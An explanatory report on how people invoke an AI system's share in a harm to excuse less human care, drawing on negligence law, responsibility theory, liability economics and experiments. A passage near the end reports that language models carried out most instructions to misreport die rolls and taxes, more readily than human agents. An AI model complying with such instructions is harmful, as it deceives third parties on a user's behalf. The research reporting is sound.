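# Blaming the AI: how shared responsibility is used to excuse lower human standards of care

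## Background: care, responsibility and the excuse

When a person relies on an AI system and someone is harmed, the system may have partly caused the harm. In this report, blaming the AI means concluding from this that the person owed less care, or is less responsible for the harm, than if they had done the work alone.

Suppose a surveyor inspects a house for a client and has an AI system turn the notes and photographs into a report. The system lists the roof timbers as sound, although two of the photographs show rot. The surveyor signs the report without reading it, the client buys the house, and the repair costs £30,000.

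This case involves four things that need to be distinguished. The first is the duty to check. A duty is what a person must do beforehand, and the surveyor had this one when signing, before anything had gone wrong. Signing the draft unread would have been a lapse even if the draft had been perfect.

Causal contribution concerns how the harm came about, and both the system's mistake and the signature contributed to it. Under the usual test, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives in *Designing Responsibility*, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Passing that test makes the person one causal factor among many, but not necessarily the main cause or morally responsible for the whole result.

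On the standard view that Thompson sets out, a person is morally responsible for the outcome only if they also acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, so that they could have done otherwise. This condition can be met to different degrees. The surveyor could easily have read the draft. Whether an AI system could ever meet such a condition is contested, but the people who built and sold it can.

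Liability, finally, is the legal consequence, such as a fine or compensation. Courts can divide it among several parties. CALI's law-school textbook *Introduction to Negligence* explains that under strict liability, it can even fall on someone who did nothing wrong. People often confuse liability with responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing narrowly on who must pay hides other useful questions, such as who is answerable. Someone who is answerable must explain a decision and bear consequences if the explanation fails. Even if an insurer paid the client's whole £30,000, the surveyor would still have to explain the signature.

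### Negligence and the standard of care

Most legal disputes about carelessness fall under negligence. The injured party has to prove four elements, which CALI lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. The surveyor owed the client care (duty), failed to take enough of it by signing without reading (breach), and so caused (causation) a loss that the law recognises (damages).

The last two elements matter for the lawsuit but not for judging whether the person was careful. In an example from VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts*, a painter whose bucket lands on his own car has given nobody else grounds to sue, but he was as careless as if it had landed on a customer's. On causation, courts ask whether the careless aspect of the act caused the injury, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*. This matters a good deal for AI-drafted work, because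 signing a draft unread is careless but leads to liability only for errors that a proper reading would have caught.

Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care, the level of caution that the law or a profession expects of a reasonable person in a given role. The standard is objective, so it doesn't drop for someone who is doing their best. In the leading English case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a man born clumsy may get some allowance "in the courts of heaven", but his slips are just as troublesome to his neighbours. The surveyor's sincere trust in the software is therefore no defence unless a reasonable surveyor would have trusted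 it that far.

The standard is reasonable care, not perfect care, and what is reasonable changes as technology does. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Washington held that a county need not build bridge railings strong enough to stop a speeding car, partly because of the cost. Forty years later the same court declined to treat those views on engineering and expense as settled, and let a driver argue to a jury that a cheap barrier would have stopped a slow car. CALI reprints both cases.

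Professional custom is usually good evidence of what is reasonable, but it does not always settle the matter. The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American appeal reproduced in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter after a fairly mild morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because their private radio sets were broken and the owner had not supplied any. Only one company in the business supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt available new equipment.

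The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise treats following custom as evidence of care that does not rule out negligence (quoted in Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Medicine has been the main exception, since American courts traditionally let doctors' customs set the standard. That rule has since loosened. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a British case summarised by isurv, the House of Lords held in 1997 that a doctor can be negligent despite supporting expert opinion if nobody can show the judge that the opinion is reasonable. The American Law Institute, which writes the *Restatements*, revised its medical standard in 2024 so that juries can sometimes override customary practice, though Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying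 heavily on custom for now.

If every surveyor in town signs AI drafts without reading them, that counts in favour of a surveyor who does the same, but a court could still find them all careless.

### The excuse, step by step

Written out, the excuse runs like this:

1. The AI system contributed to the harm.
2. So responsibility for the harm is shared.
3. So my responsibility is smaller than if I had acted alone.
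4. So I owed less care.

The premise about contribution is often true, but "shared" is ambiguous. It can mean only that several causes combined, or that several parties are each responsible to some degree (partial responsibility). The surveyor and the software company may well both be partially responsible. Concluding that one party's responsibility is therefore smaller usually takes an extra assumption, the pie fallacy, that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that one party's share reduces another's.

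Even if all of that is true, the conclusion about care does not follow, because the duty of care existed before there was any outcome to assign blame for. How a court divides the blame a year later cannot change how carefully the surveyor should have read the report on the day of signing.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court kept the division of damages separate from the standard of care. The lost barges leaked and their pumps failed, and Hand thought that sound barges would probably have survived the gale. The court therefore charged each tug only half the damages for the loss of its barge, but it did not lower the standard of care for the tugs. Hand reasoned that a master should not put his tow to every test that it ought to survive.

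Modern comparative fault, which divides compensation according to how far each party was at fault, has the same structure. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, also in Open Casebook, a tenant was badly cut when a bathtub door made of ordinary glass shattered. The jury put his damages at $400,000 and took off 40% for his own carelessness. New York's highest court later ordered a retrial because the jury had seen a statute that did not cover old doors, but the calculation is still a fair illustration. The deduction reduced what the landlord had to pay without making ordinary glass an acceptable choice.

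There is a better argument for checking less, and it is easy to confuse with the excuse. On the economic account of negligence that the legal scholar Richard Posner developed, a risk is excessive when the cost of reducing it is lower than the expected harm:

B < p × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, p the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Say a full reading costs the surveyor £100 of time and would catch any serious error. If one draft in 50 contains an error that would cost a client £30,000, the expected harm is £600, and the surveyor ought to read. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected harm is £30, and a quicker check might do. (A signature may also amount to a promise that somebody has read the report, in which case the sum is beside the point.)

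So using an AI system can change how much care is due. Less may be due if the surveyor has evidence before signing that the system is reliable, but more if the system makes plausible mistakes that no surveyor would make. A colleague who reviews every report also lowers p, the probability of harm, provided the colleague actually reads them. Other theorists reject Posner's cost calculation. Ernest Weinrib, a leading critic, asks instead whether the defendant was careful enough towards this particular claimant. On either view, pointing out that someone or something else contributed is not enough to excuse the defendant.

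People use the excuse at two different times. After the harm, they use it to deflect blame, as when a surveyor tells a client that the software got it wrong. Before the harm, they use it as a reason, often an unspoken one, to check less. They assume that the software is good, that the vendor tests it, and that somebody in the office will probably look. Deflecting blame may deprive the client of compensation or an honest account, but the harm has already happened by then, whereas checking less lets the error reach the client in the first place. The two uses are connected, since a surveyor who expects the excuse to work later has less reason to check now.

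### When blaming the AI is fair

Sometimes the AI's part in a harm counts in the human's favour. Suppose the surveyor had checked the draft against the photographs and corrected it, but a software fault then restored the old text in the client's copy. If no reasonable check would have found the fault, the surveyor met the standard of care and has a valid answer to the client's complaint.

Fair mitigation of this kind depends on what the person could have known or done. The excuse requires only that there was another contributor, so a surveyor who read nothing can use it as easily as one who read every line.

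The usual excuse is ignorance. According to Thompson, ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse an executive who should have known that subordinates were likely to make a certain kind of mistake, even if the executive did not foresee the specific one. By the same reasoning, "I had no idea it would get the roof wrong" is a weak excuse from anyone who knew that AI drafts contain errors.

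Hidden defects are also a limited excuse, as Hand's reasoning about the barges shows. He accepted that a gale will open up weak spots in a hull "which no diligence can discover", so a leak alone did not make a barge unfit. But pumps are there to deal with such leaks, and the pumps had failed. Someone who knows that a system has faults no inspection will reveal may escape blame for missing a particular fault and still owe some precaution against faults in general, such as a second source for the facts that matter most.

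Time pressure also affects how much blame the surveyor deserves. If the firm allows ten minutes per report, a full reading may not have been a real option. Thompson argues that having few choices does not remove responsibility, but that praise and blame must take account of the alternatives that were realistically open. The surveyor could perhaps have complained or refused to sign, but much of the criticism belongs to whoever set the ten-minute limit. Ignoring this leads to the reverse error, the moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

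### Diffusion of responsibility, many hands and the responsibility gap

The excuse draws much of its plausibility from three ideas with respectable origins, two of them older than modern AI.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible when others are involved, and of onlookers to hold them less responsible. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes the classic experiment, which was prompted by newspaper reports, since disputed, that 38 people had watched a murder in New York and done nothing. Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four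 others were.

Darley and Latané proposed that responsibility for helping and potential blame for not helping both spread across a group. That is close to the distinction between checking less and deflecting blame. Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups also reported that the other listeners had made no difference to their behaviour, which suggests that people can fail to notice the effect in themselves. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues later used brain recordings to test whether diffusion is merely a flattering explanation that people give afterwards. They found that it reduces the sense of agency itself, along with people's monitoring of what their actions lead to. Both studies concern the presence of other people, so a machine might not have the same effect.

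The problem of many hands concerns responsibility in organisations. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, but he did not conclude that nobody is. In a later essay, he pointed out that if one official could be excused because someone else would have done the same thing, each of the others could be excused in turn, and no one would be responsible for something they all did. He concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed what one could fairly charge to the individuals, even added together. His remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee the organisation's structure and correct it, so that next time it is clear who failed. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that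 even the conclusion that such a shortfall exists is "too quick" and comes largely from faulty method.

The responsibility gap is a harm for which no human seems properly blameable. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who turned to philosophy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. The philosopher John Danaher called the journal that published the article obscure, but the article had become the subject of lively debate by the time The Irish Times (2023) interviewed Matthias. He was hardly excusing companies, since he told the newspaper that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

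His argument is strongest where a machine acts before anyone can check what it will do. It is much weaker in the surveyor's case, because the surveyor only had to read the finished draft, not predict what the system would write.

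## Does another party's responsibility reduce one's own?

Several people could usually be held responsible for a harm involving AI, so the excuse depends on whether sharing responsibility reduces each person's own. In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the American philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that a person's responsibility decreases as more people take part. If it did, anyone planning a murder could reduce their own responsibility to almost nothing by recruiting enough helpers.

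In 2021 the philosopher Alex Kaiserman named the pie fallacy and revised Zimmerman's case against it. He accepts Zimmerman's underlying principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on that person, the outcome and the connection between them. But he thinks Zimmerman overlooked cases in which a person is less responsible when others are also involved.

According to Kaiserman, the connection has three dimensions. The causal dimension is how much the person's action contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how freely the person acted. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the loss but isn't responsible for it. The epistemic dimension is what the person could reasonably have foreseen. Someone who takes a dog to the park on a bright day isn't responsible if lightning strikes it.

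### Three shootings

Kaiserman tests the principle on three shootings, which he borrowed from Sara Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*:

- One Assassin: A shoots V, who dies.
- Two Assassins: A and B shoot V at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him.
- Two Assassins (Hardy Victim): A and B shoot V at the same moment, but V is unusually tough. Neither of them knows that it takes two bullets to kill him.

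Zimmerman's view implies that A is equally responsible for the death in all three cases. Kaiserman agrees about Two Assassins, where A's bullet does exactly what it did in One Assassin and B's bullet doesn't change that. This is enough to refute the pie fallacy. If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, A would be less responsible in Two Assassins than in One Assassin.

He disagrees about the Hardy Victim. There A's bullet only helped to cause the death, so A is less responsible for it than in the other two cases, and how much less depends on what each bullet contributed. A's responsibility is lower because A's own shot contributed less to the death, not because B's guilt takes a slice of the pie. It would be the same if B had reasonably believed that the second gun held blanks, or if there had been no B and that gun had gone off by itself on a shelf.

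Zimmerman argued against making this exception. Every shot depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and nobody thinks these make A less responsible. He saw no reason to treat a second bullet differently. Kaiserman answers that when people judge responsibility, they hold some facts fixed as background and count only the rest as causes. The background is mostly whatever is normal, meaning common, working as designed or complying with the rules.

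The dispute is unresolved. Bernstein argues that the leading theories of causation can't account for the differences in contribution that matter morally, which is a problem for anyone who says that A's bullet did "less". The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that gives the opposite results to Kaiserman's. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. A voter in a 5–4 majority scores 1, while a voter in a 9–0 majority scores 1/5, because four others would first have to switch sides. On this measure, A is fully responsible in the Hardy Victim case, where the death depends on A's shot, and less responsible in Two Assassins, where it doesn't. Kaiserman thinks the measure is an example of the pie fallacy.

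### A fabricated citation and a missing check

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research tool for precedents and it invents one. The lawyer files the brief without looking the case up, the judge notices, and the client has to pay £500 in wasted costs. Both failures were necessary for the loss, because the unchecked brief would have done no damage if the tool had returned a real case, and the invented case would not have reached the judge if the lawyer had checked it.

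That makes it a Hardy Victim case. On Kaiserman's account, the lawyer who used the tool is less responsible for the £500 than a lawyer who misremembered a precedent and then failed to look it up, because the second lawyer committed both failures and so contributed more to the loss. The excuse may therefore be partly right about responsibility for the outcome.

The lawyer's contribution would be just as small if no one else were to blame, for example if a hobbyist had given the tool away with a clear warning, or if a failing disk had garbled the citation. So the software company's blame isn't what reduces the lawyer's. The lawyer also gains nothing by arguing that an AI system can be responsible for things, because the lawyer's own responsibility doesn't depend on whether it can.

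Even this much may be too generous. If research tools invent cases so often that every lawyer expects it, the lawyer's failure to check starts to look like the cause, and the invention like a background condition. I don't think this is decisive, because nobody designed the tools to invent cases, however often they do it. Still, the excuse gets weaker as the fault becomes better known. On Chockler and Halpern's measure it fails outright, because checking would have prevented the loss.

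The agential and epistemic dimensions don't reduce the lawyer's responsibility either, since nobody forced the lawyer to file and the risk was foreseeable. Being less responsible for an outcome also doesn't always mean deserving less blame. Kaiserman notes that A may be just as blameworthy in the Hardy Victim case as in One Assassin, since A thought one bullet would be enough and had no control over how tough the victim was. Similarly, a lawyer who doesn't check has no control over whether a particular brief contains an invented case.

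The duty to check is a separate matter, as it was for the surveyor. Checking is meant to catch mistakes that came from somewhere else, so if the tool's mistake reduced the duty, the duty would shrink in the cases it exists for. The check is still required even though courts can vary the consequences afterwards, for instance by sanctioning co-signing lawyers in proportion to what each did, and California's statute on AI harms leaves room for arguments about comparative fault.

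For the same reason, the software company can't excuse itself by blaming the lawyer. According to Kaiserman, people tend to hold someone fully responsible for a harm that came about through another person's action if that action was a normal response to the situation. If a passenger breaks a leg jumping in fear from a reckless driver's car, the driver is responsible for the injury. A company that sells a research tool knowing that most customers won't check the results has a weaker excuse than one whose customers normally do, though customers who don't check are still responsible too.

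### The best case for the excuse

A defender of the excuse could instead argue from the division of labour, without assuming that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out. Nobody can verify everything. Lawyers rely on publishers to print statutes correctly, and accountants don't redo a calculator's sums by hand. If a vendor tests every citation against a database and charges for the service, it can probably prevent errors more cheaply than its customers can. It seems unfair to make each lawyer spend an hour repeating work that the client has already paid for, so on this view the vendor's duty reduces the lawyer's.

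Much of this is correct, but it works only because the vendor's testing is reliable, and a tool can be reliable without anyone else being responsible for it. If a free tool with no company behind it had got 10,000 citations right in independent tests, a lighter check would be reasonable, although the lawyer would have nobody else to blame for an error. If a company accepted full responsibility by contract but its tool got one citation in ten wrong, the lawyer would have someone to blame and perhaps to sue, but should still look up the cases, because an error would leave the client in court with a false citation.

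A lawyer may have a fair complaint about spending time to contain a risk that the AI company created. But the lawyer can take that up with the company, by paying less for the tool or claiming back part of any damages. Skipping the check of the tool's output shifts the risk to the client, who had no part in the arrangement.

If the vendor tests lightly because it expects lawyers to check the output, and the lawyers check lightly because they expect the vendor to have tested the tool, each is relying on work the other isn't doing. A lawyer who wants to rely on the vendor's testing needs to find out what it covers.

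### Agency laundering

Clients may want an explanation as well as their money, and blaming the software can prevent them from getting one. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe this as a wrong in its own right. Agency laundering means obscuring one's own responsibility by letting a technology or process take some action and so blocking demands for an account. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illicit cash with legitimate income to hide its source. A person or organisation launders its agency if it:

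1. is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. ensures that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, has a causal part in what happens there;
3. presents that thing, openly or by implication, as having morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. thereby obscures how much it caused itself; and
5. as a result fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

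One of their examples is the Houston school district, which set out in 2012 to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. It rated teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary system that compares pupils' results in annual tests. In each of the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left the district. Teachers couldn't audit their scores, and the district refused to correct individual mistakes because changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everybody and might alter all the others. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal court sided with them on due process.

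The district defended EVAAS, the algorithm it used in deciding which teachers to dismiss, as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. It may have been, but the district was dismissing people for bad teaching, and pupils' progress in tests is poor evidence of how well someone teaches. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such scores. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, but it kept attention on what the algorithm did well and never adequately explained to the dismissed teachers why it had chosen to fire people this way.

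Using an algorithm in a serious decision isn't always laundering. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, he referred to a risk score from a program called COMPAS but also gave his own reasons. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges must support any use of the scores with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues think this kept responsibility with the judge. If he had deliberated carefully but written only that he agreed with COMPAS, they would call it laundering, even though he had otherwise done his job.

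Laundering responsibility is therefore a different failing from carelessness. A lawyer who admits to using a research tool without looking up the cases has been careless but hasn't laundered responsibility. A lawyer who answers the client's questions by praising the tool's reputation may be doing both.

A responsibility gap is different again, because it requires that no human can properly be blamed. Matthias's examples included an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues ask what the manufacturer did before the accident. If it sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, it bears some responsibility, whatever the toy learned later. This becomes laundering only if the manufacturer claims that nobody could have anticipated the injury because the learning process was opaque. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether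 genuine gaps exist, but they show that claiming one can hide responsibility that somebody does have.

### How divided liability affects care

Dividing the bill may leave the duty to check untouched and still weaken the incentive to carry it out. Economists of law have long worked on this problem, and Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, is one of the founding analyses. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong, such as negligence.)

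Take the lawyer again, and suppose that looking up the citations costs £30 of time and cuts the chance of the £500 loss from 10% to 2%. The expected loss falls from £50 to £10. The check saves £40 and costs £30, so the lawyer ought to do it. Whether a lawyer who cares only about money will do it depends on who pays:

| Rule | Cost of skipping | Cost of checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer always pays half the loss | £25 | £30 + £5 = £35 | Skips |
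| The lawyer pays the whole loss if careless, nothing if careful | £50 | £30 | Checks |
| As above, but a second party is also at fault and they split the loss | £25 | £30 | Skips |

A lawyer who always pays half gets only £20 of the £40 benefit, so the check isn't worth £30 to them. Their share would have to exceed 75% before it was. The second rule is ordinary negligence with no one else at fault. It works because checking removes the liability altogether. (If the court charges the lawyer only for losses that a check would have prevented, skipping costs £40 instead of £50, which is still more than £30.)

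The last row shows the excuse in financial terms. The lawyer's check is as useful as before, but skipping it costs the lawyer half as much because someone else is also at fault.

Care by everyone can still be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. This holds if each party's care costs less than that party would have to pay for being the only careless one. Under negligence, a careful party pays no damages. So if everyone else is careful, a lawyer who doesn't take care faces the £50 liability in the second row, which is more than the £30 cost of care.

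Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider two firms that dump waste at one landfill. They assume that the law sets the standard of care at the socially best level, that both firms can pay, and that liability is joint and several, which allows the victim to collect the full damages from any careless defendant. The only equilibrium is then for both firms to take care. If both were careless, they would together owe more than they had saved. However a court divided the damages, at least one firm would pay more than it had saved and would do better to take care. The other firm would then face the whole loss, so it would take care as well.

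The table's last row seems to conflict with this because it leaves out how the two parties' precautions interact. Suppose the second party also has a £30 precaution, and the chance of the loss rises to 18% if both parties skip theirs. The expected loss is then £90. The lawyer's half is £45, which is more than the £30 cost of checking, so the lawyer checks even if the other party takes no precaution. The lawyer's half falls below £30 only if the chance of loss with both careless is under 12%. If that chance stays at 10%, the two precautions together cost £60 and reduce the expected loss by only £40, so a sensible standard wouldn't require both.

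Shared liability can still lead both parties to skip a check when one check would be enough and either could do it. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter imagine two factories on a lake. A filter costs 6, pollution would do 10 of harm, and one filter is enough to prevent it. If neither factory installs a filter, each pays 5, which is less than the filter costs, so neither installs one. Two lawyers who sign the same brief face the same choice if either could look up the citations. Each compares a £25 share of the liability with the £30 cost of checking, and leaves the check to the other. If the firm makes the check one lawyer's job, and the court accepts that the other was entitled to rely on it, that lawyer faces the full £50 and does the check.

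Shared liability can also produce too much care. Suppose pollution from two factories does 10 of harm to a lake, and preventing it takes a filter at each factory, at 6 apiece. The filters would cost 12 in total, more than the harm, so the factories should install neither. But once one factory has a filter, the other would have to pay for all the harm, so it spends 6 to avoid paying 10. Guttel and colleagues point out that changing how the law divides liability doesn't help, because a factory with a filter owes nothing and the other would still owe the full 10.

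Shared responsibility is more likely to weaken the incentive to take care when part of the loss is attributed to someone who doesn't have to pay for it. Under several liability, each careless defendant owes only its own share. In Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill, shares follow the amount of waste, so a careful firm's waste still counts as part of the cause, but the victim can't recover that part from anyone. If half the client's loss were attributed to a careful second party in this way, the lawyer would again be comparing £25 with £30, and care by both would no longer be an equilibrium. Dividing the loss by fault avoids this because a careful party is assigned no share.

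Insolvency has a similar effect. If the second party is careless and bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the lawyer pay the full loss, while several liability makes the lawyer pay only half. But liability for the full loss deters only people with enough assets to lose. A lawyer with less than £300 expects to lose less than £30 by skipping. Kornhauser and Revesz find that neither rule is always better when defendants may be unable to pay.

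An AI system is an extreme case of a party that can't pay. American law doesn't treat it as a legal person, so it can't bear legal fault, but jurors may blame it anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 mock jurors each judged two cases from a set that included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent of them put some of it on the AI. The experimenters then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

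When blame shifts to the victim, the victim receives less compensation, and can receive none in states that bar claims by victims with any fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users jointly and severally liable if they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The experiment can't show whether the jurors thought of responsibility as a fixed total, because they had to divide it into percentages, as real juries often must.

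The law divides damages mainly so that victims get back only what they lost, but a rule meant to create incentives doesn't need that limit. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a rule that charges each party for all the damage its own conduct added. The economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson analysed this rule in 1991. In the case of the fabricated citation, the lawyer and the software company would each pay £500, because avoiding either failure would have prevented the loss. Both would have the full incentive to take care, and together they would pay twice what the client lost.

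### Adding an AI company to the model

Unlike the lawyer in the example, real users often don't know the odds. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, applies the same comparison of costs and risks to human oversight and observes that AI systems fail opaquely and often at scale. Courts may also have trouble telling how careful a user was, because a user can click "approve" after ten minutes' thought or after none.

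Oytana and Obidzinski (2025) model both problems in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. A company chooses how accurate to make an AI adviser, and a user chooses how much thought to add. Nobody else can observe the user's thinking, so a court can't make liability depend on it. If users judge the adviser's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes them pay for all the harm, whether or not they were careful. In the lawyer's case, skipping the check would then cost £50 and doing it would cost £40 (£30 for the check and £10 for the remaining risk), so the lawyer checks. The company still has a reason to make the adviser accurate, because users will pay less for one that exposes them to claims.

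Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, changes this. A lawyer who thinks the tool fails half as often as it does will expect to save only £20 by checking, and will skip the check even when liable for everything. Oytana and Obidzinski show that shifting some liability to the company can then help, because the company profits less from its customers' overconfidence in the tool and usually moves towards a better level of accuracy. Under certain conditions, users also put in more effort. This is a respectable argument for sharing liability, but it is close to the opposite of the excuse, since part of its purpose is to get users to check more.

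*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a user who can pay to double-check an AI system's output. User liability gives the right incentive to check, while developer liability distorts it, partly because people may then use the AI to pass on liability if something goes wrong. But when users can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, the developer invests only if it faces liability. In the model, user liability is therefore better only where human checking is critical, and developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking. The transition may be awkward, because greater accuracy can lead people to stop checking while checks are still worth doing.

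They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays, but only if the user supervised the system. "The AI did it" would then be a defence only for a user who checked and missed the error. The drawback is that courts need evidence of the supervision. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a similar rule for robots, in which operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers pay when neither was negligent.

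In medicine, *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) identifies two liability rules that lead both AI producers and doctors to take efficient care. One holds producers liable regardless of fault and doctors liable only for carelessness. The other puts full liability on the doctor. So the models differ on who should pay in general, and a company's share of the damages can be anything from nothing to nearly all. They differ less on the user's liability. If human checking matters, a careless user usually has to remain liable for something.

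Much depends on what a court can find out after harm occurs. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, considers an AI system that acts as the doctor, with a patient who may not follow its instructions. Liability for the system's faults gives the right incentives if the medical record separates those faults from the patient's lapses and the natural course of the disease. If the record is too coarse, any payment that penalizes the system's faults also insures the patient against their own carelessness. Where several causes combined, Chan proposes that courts use a score for marginal responsibility instead of naming the most likely cause. But he also expects developers to shape the record, since their future liability depends on it.

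## Experiments on care and blame when people work with AI

The economic models of liability assume that people compare the cost of a check with what they would have to pay for skipping it. Experiments can test how much care people actually take when an AI system shares the work, and how they and others assign blame afterwards. These two questions need separate evidence, because people might take less care with an AI's help and not be excused for it, or take just as much care and still blame the AI when something goes wrong.

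### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people become less honest when a machine acts for them. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

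In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

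Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" is plainly ordering a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and claim not to have known what it would do. Köbis and colleagues predicted that this deniability would lower honesty, and it did. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

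The exact percentages depend partly on the design of the dial. It had seven settings and only the one at one end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had a 14% chance of counting as honest. A careless setting could raise the reported total but never lower it. Relabelling the ends of the dial didn't change the results, but the 15% honesty rate doesn't mean that the other 85% set out to cheat as much as they could.

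These two studies also don't show that machines bring out more dishonesty than human helpers do, since the comparison group didn't delegate at all. To test that, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and for an AI one. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a later experiment, people earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 83% of their earnings and human agents to declare 85%.

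People used human agents in this way before they had AI ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, from 2022, cites an experiment in which participants tended to pick the agents who would give away the least money. But in its own experiment, a game about averting a shared loss, people became more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents. The dishonesty in the dice task therefore seems to come more from being able to leave the cheating unspecified than from using a machine. Instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now use AI, led to about as much cheating as explicit rules did and far less than the dial did.

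The human and AI agents differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to people, who earned more if they complied, and to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Across the dice and tax tasks, the human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Ending the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting reduced the models' compliance the most. In the dice task, three of the four models still mostly complied after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Newer models have since surpassed all four, so these rates may be out of date.

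A human assistant may refuse an improper instruction, which protects everyone involved, including the person who gave it. People who assume an AI tool would also refuse may be relying on protection they don't have.

### From dishonesty to carelessness

Cheating differs from signing a draft without reading it, because the cheat wants a false result and the careless signer would prefer a correct one. An estate agent who tells an AI tool to make a flat sound as attractive as possible, and then doesn't read the description, is guilty of a bit of both. The dice experiments are relevant to carelessness mainly because they show that people will let a machine do what they wouldn't do themselves.

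Measuring care directly requires recording whether people open the source documents, how long they read, or how many planted errors they catch. Some experiments on accountability and automation bias do this, and they are discussed later, alongside the rules that name a responsible person.

Asking people about their effort is a poor substitute for measuring how carefully they worked. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students learned whether an answer was right and then rated how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. These ratings show how people explain a result, but a student who blames the AI for a wrong answer may still have checked that answer thoroughly.

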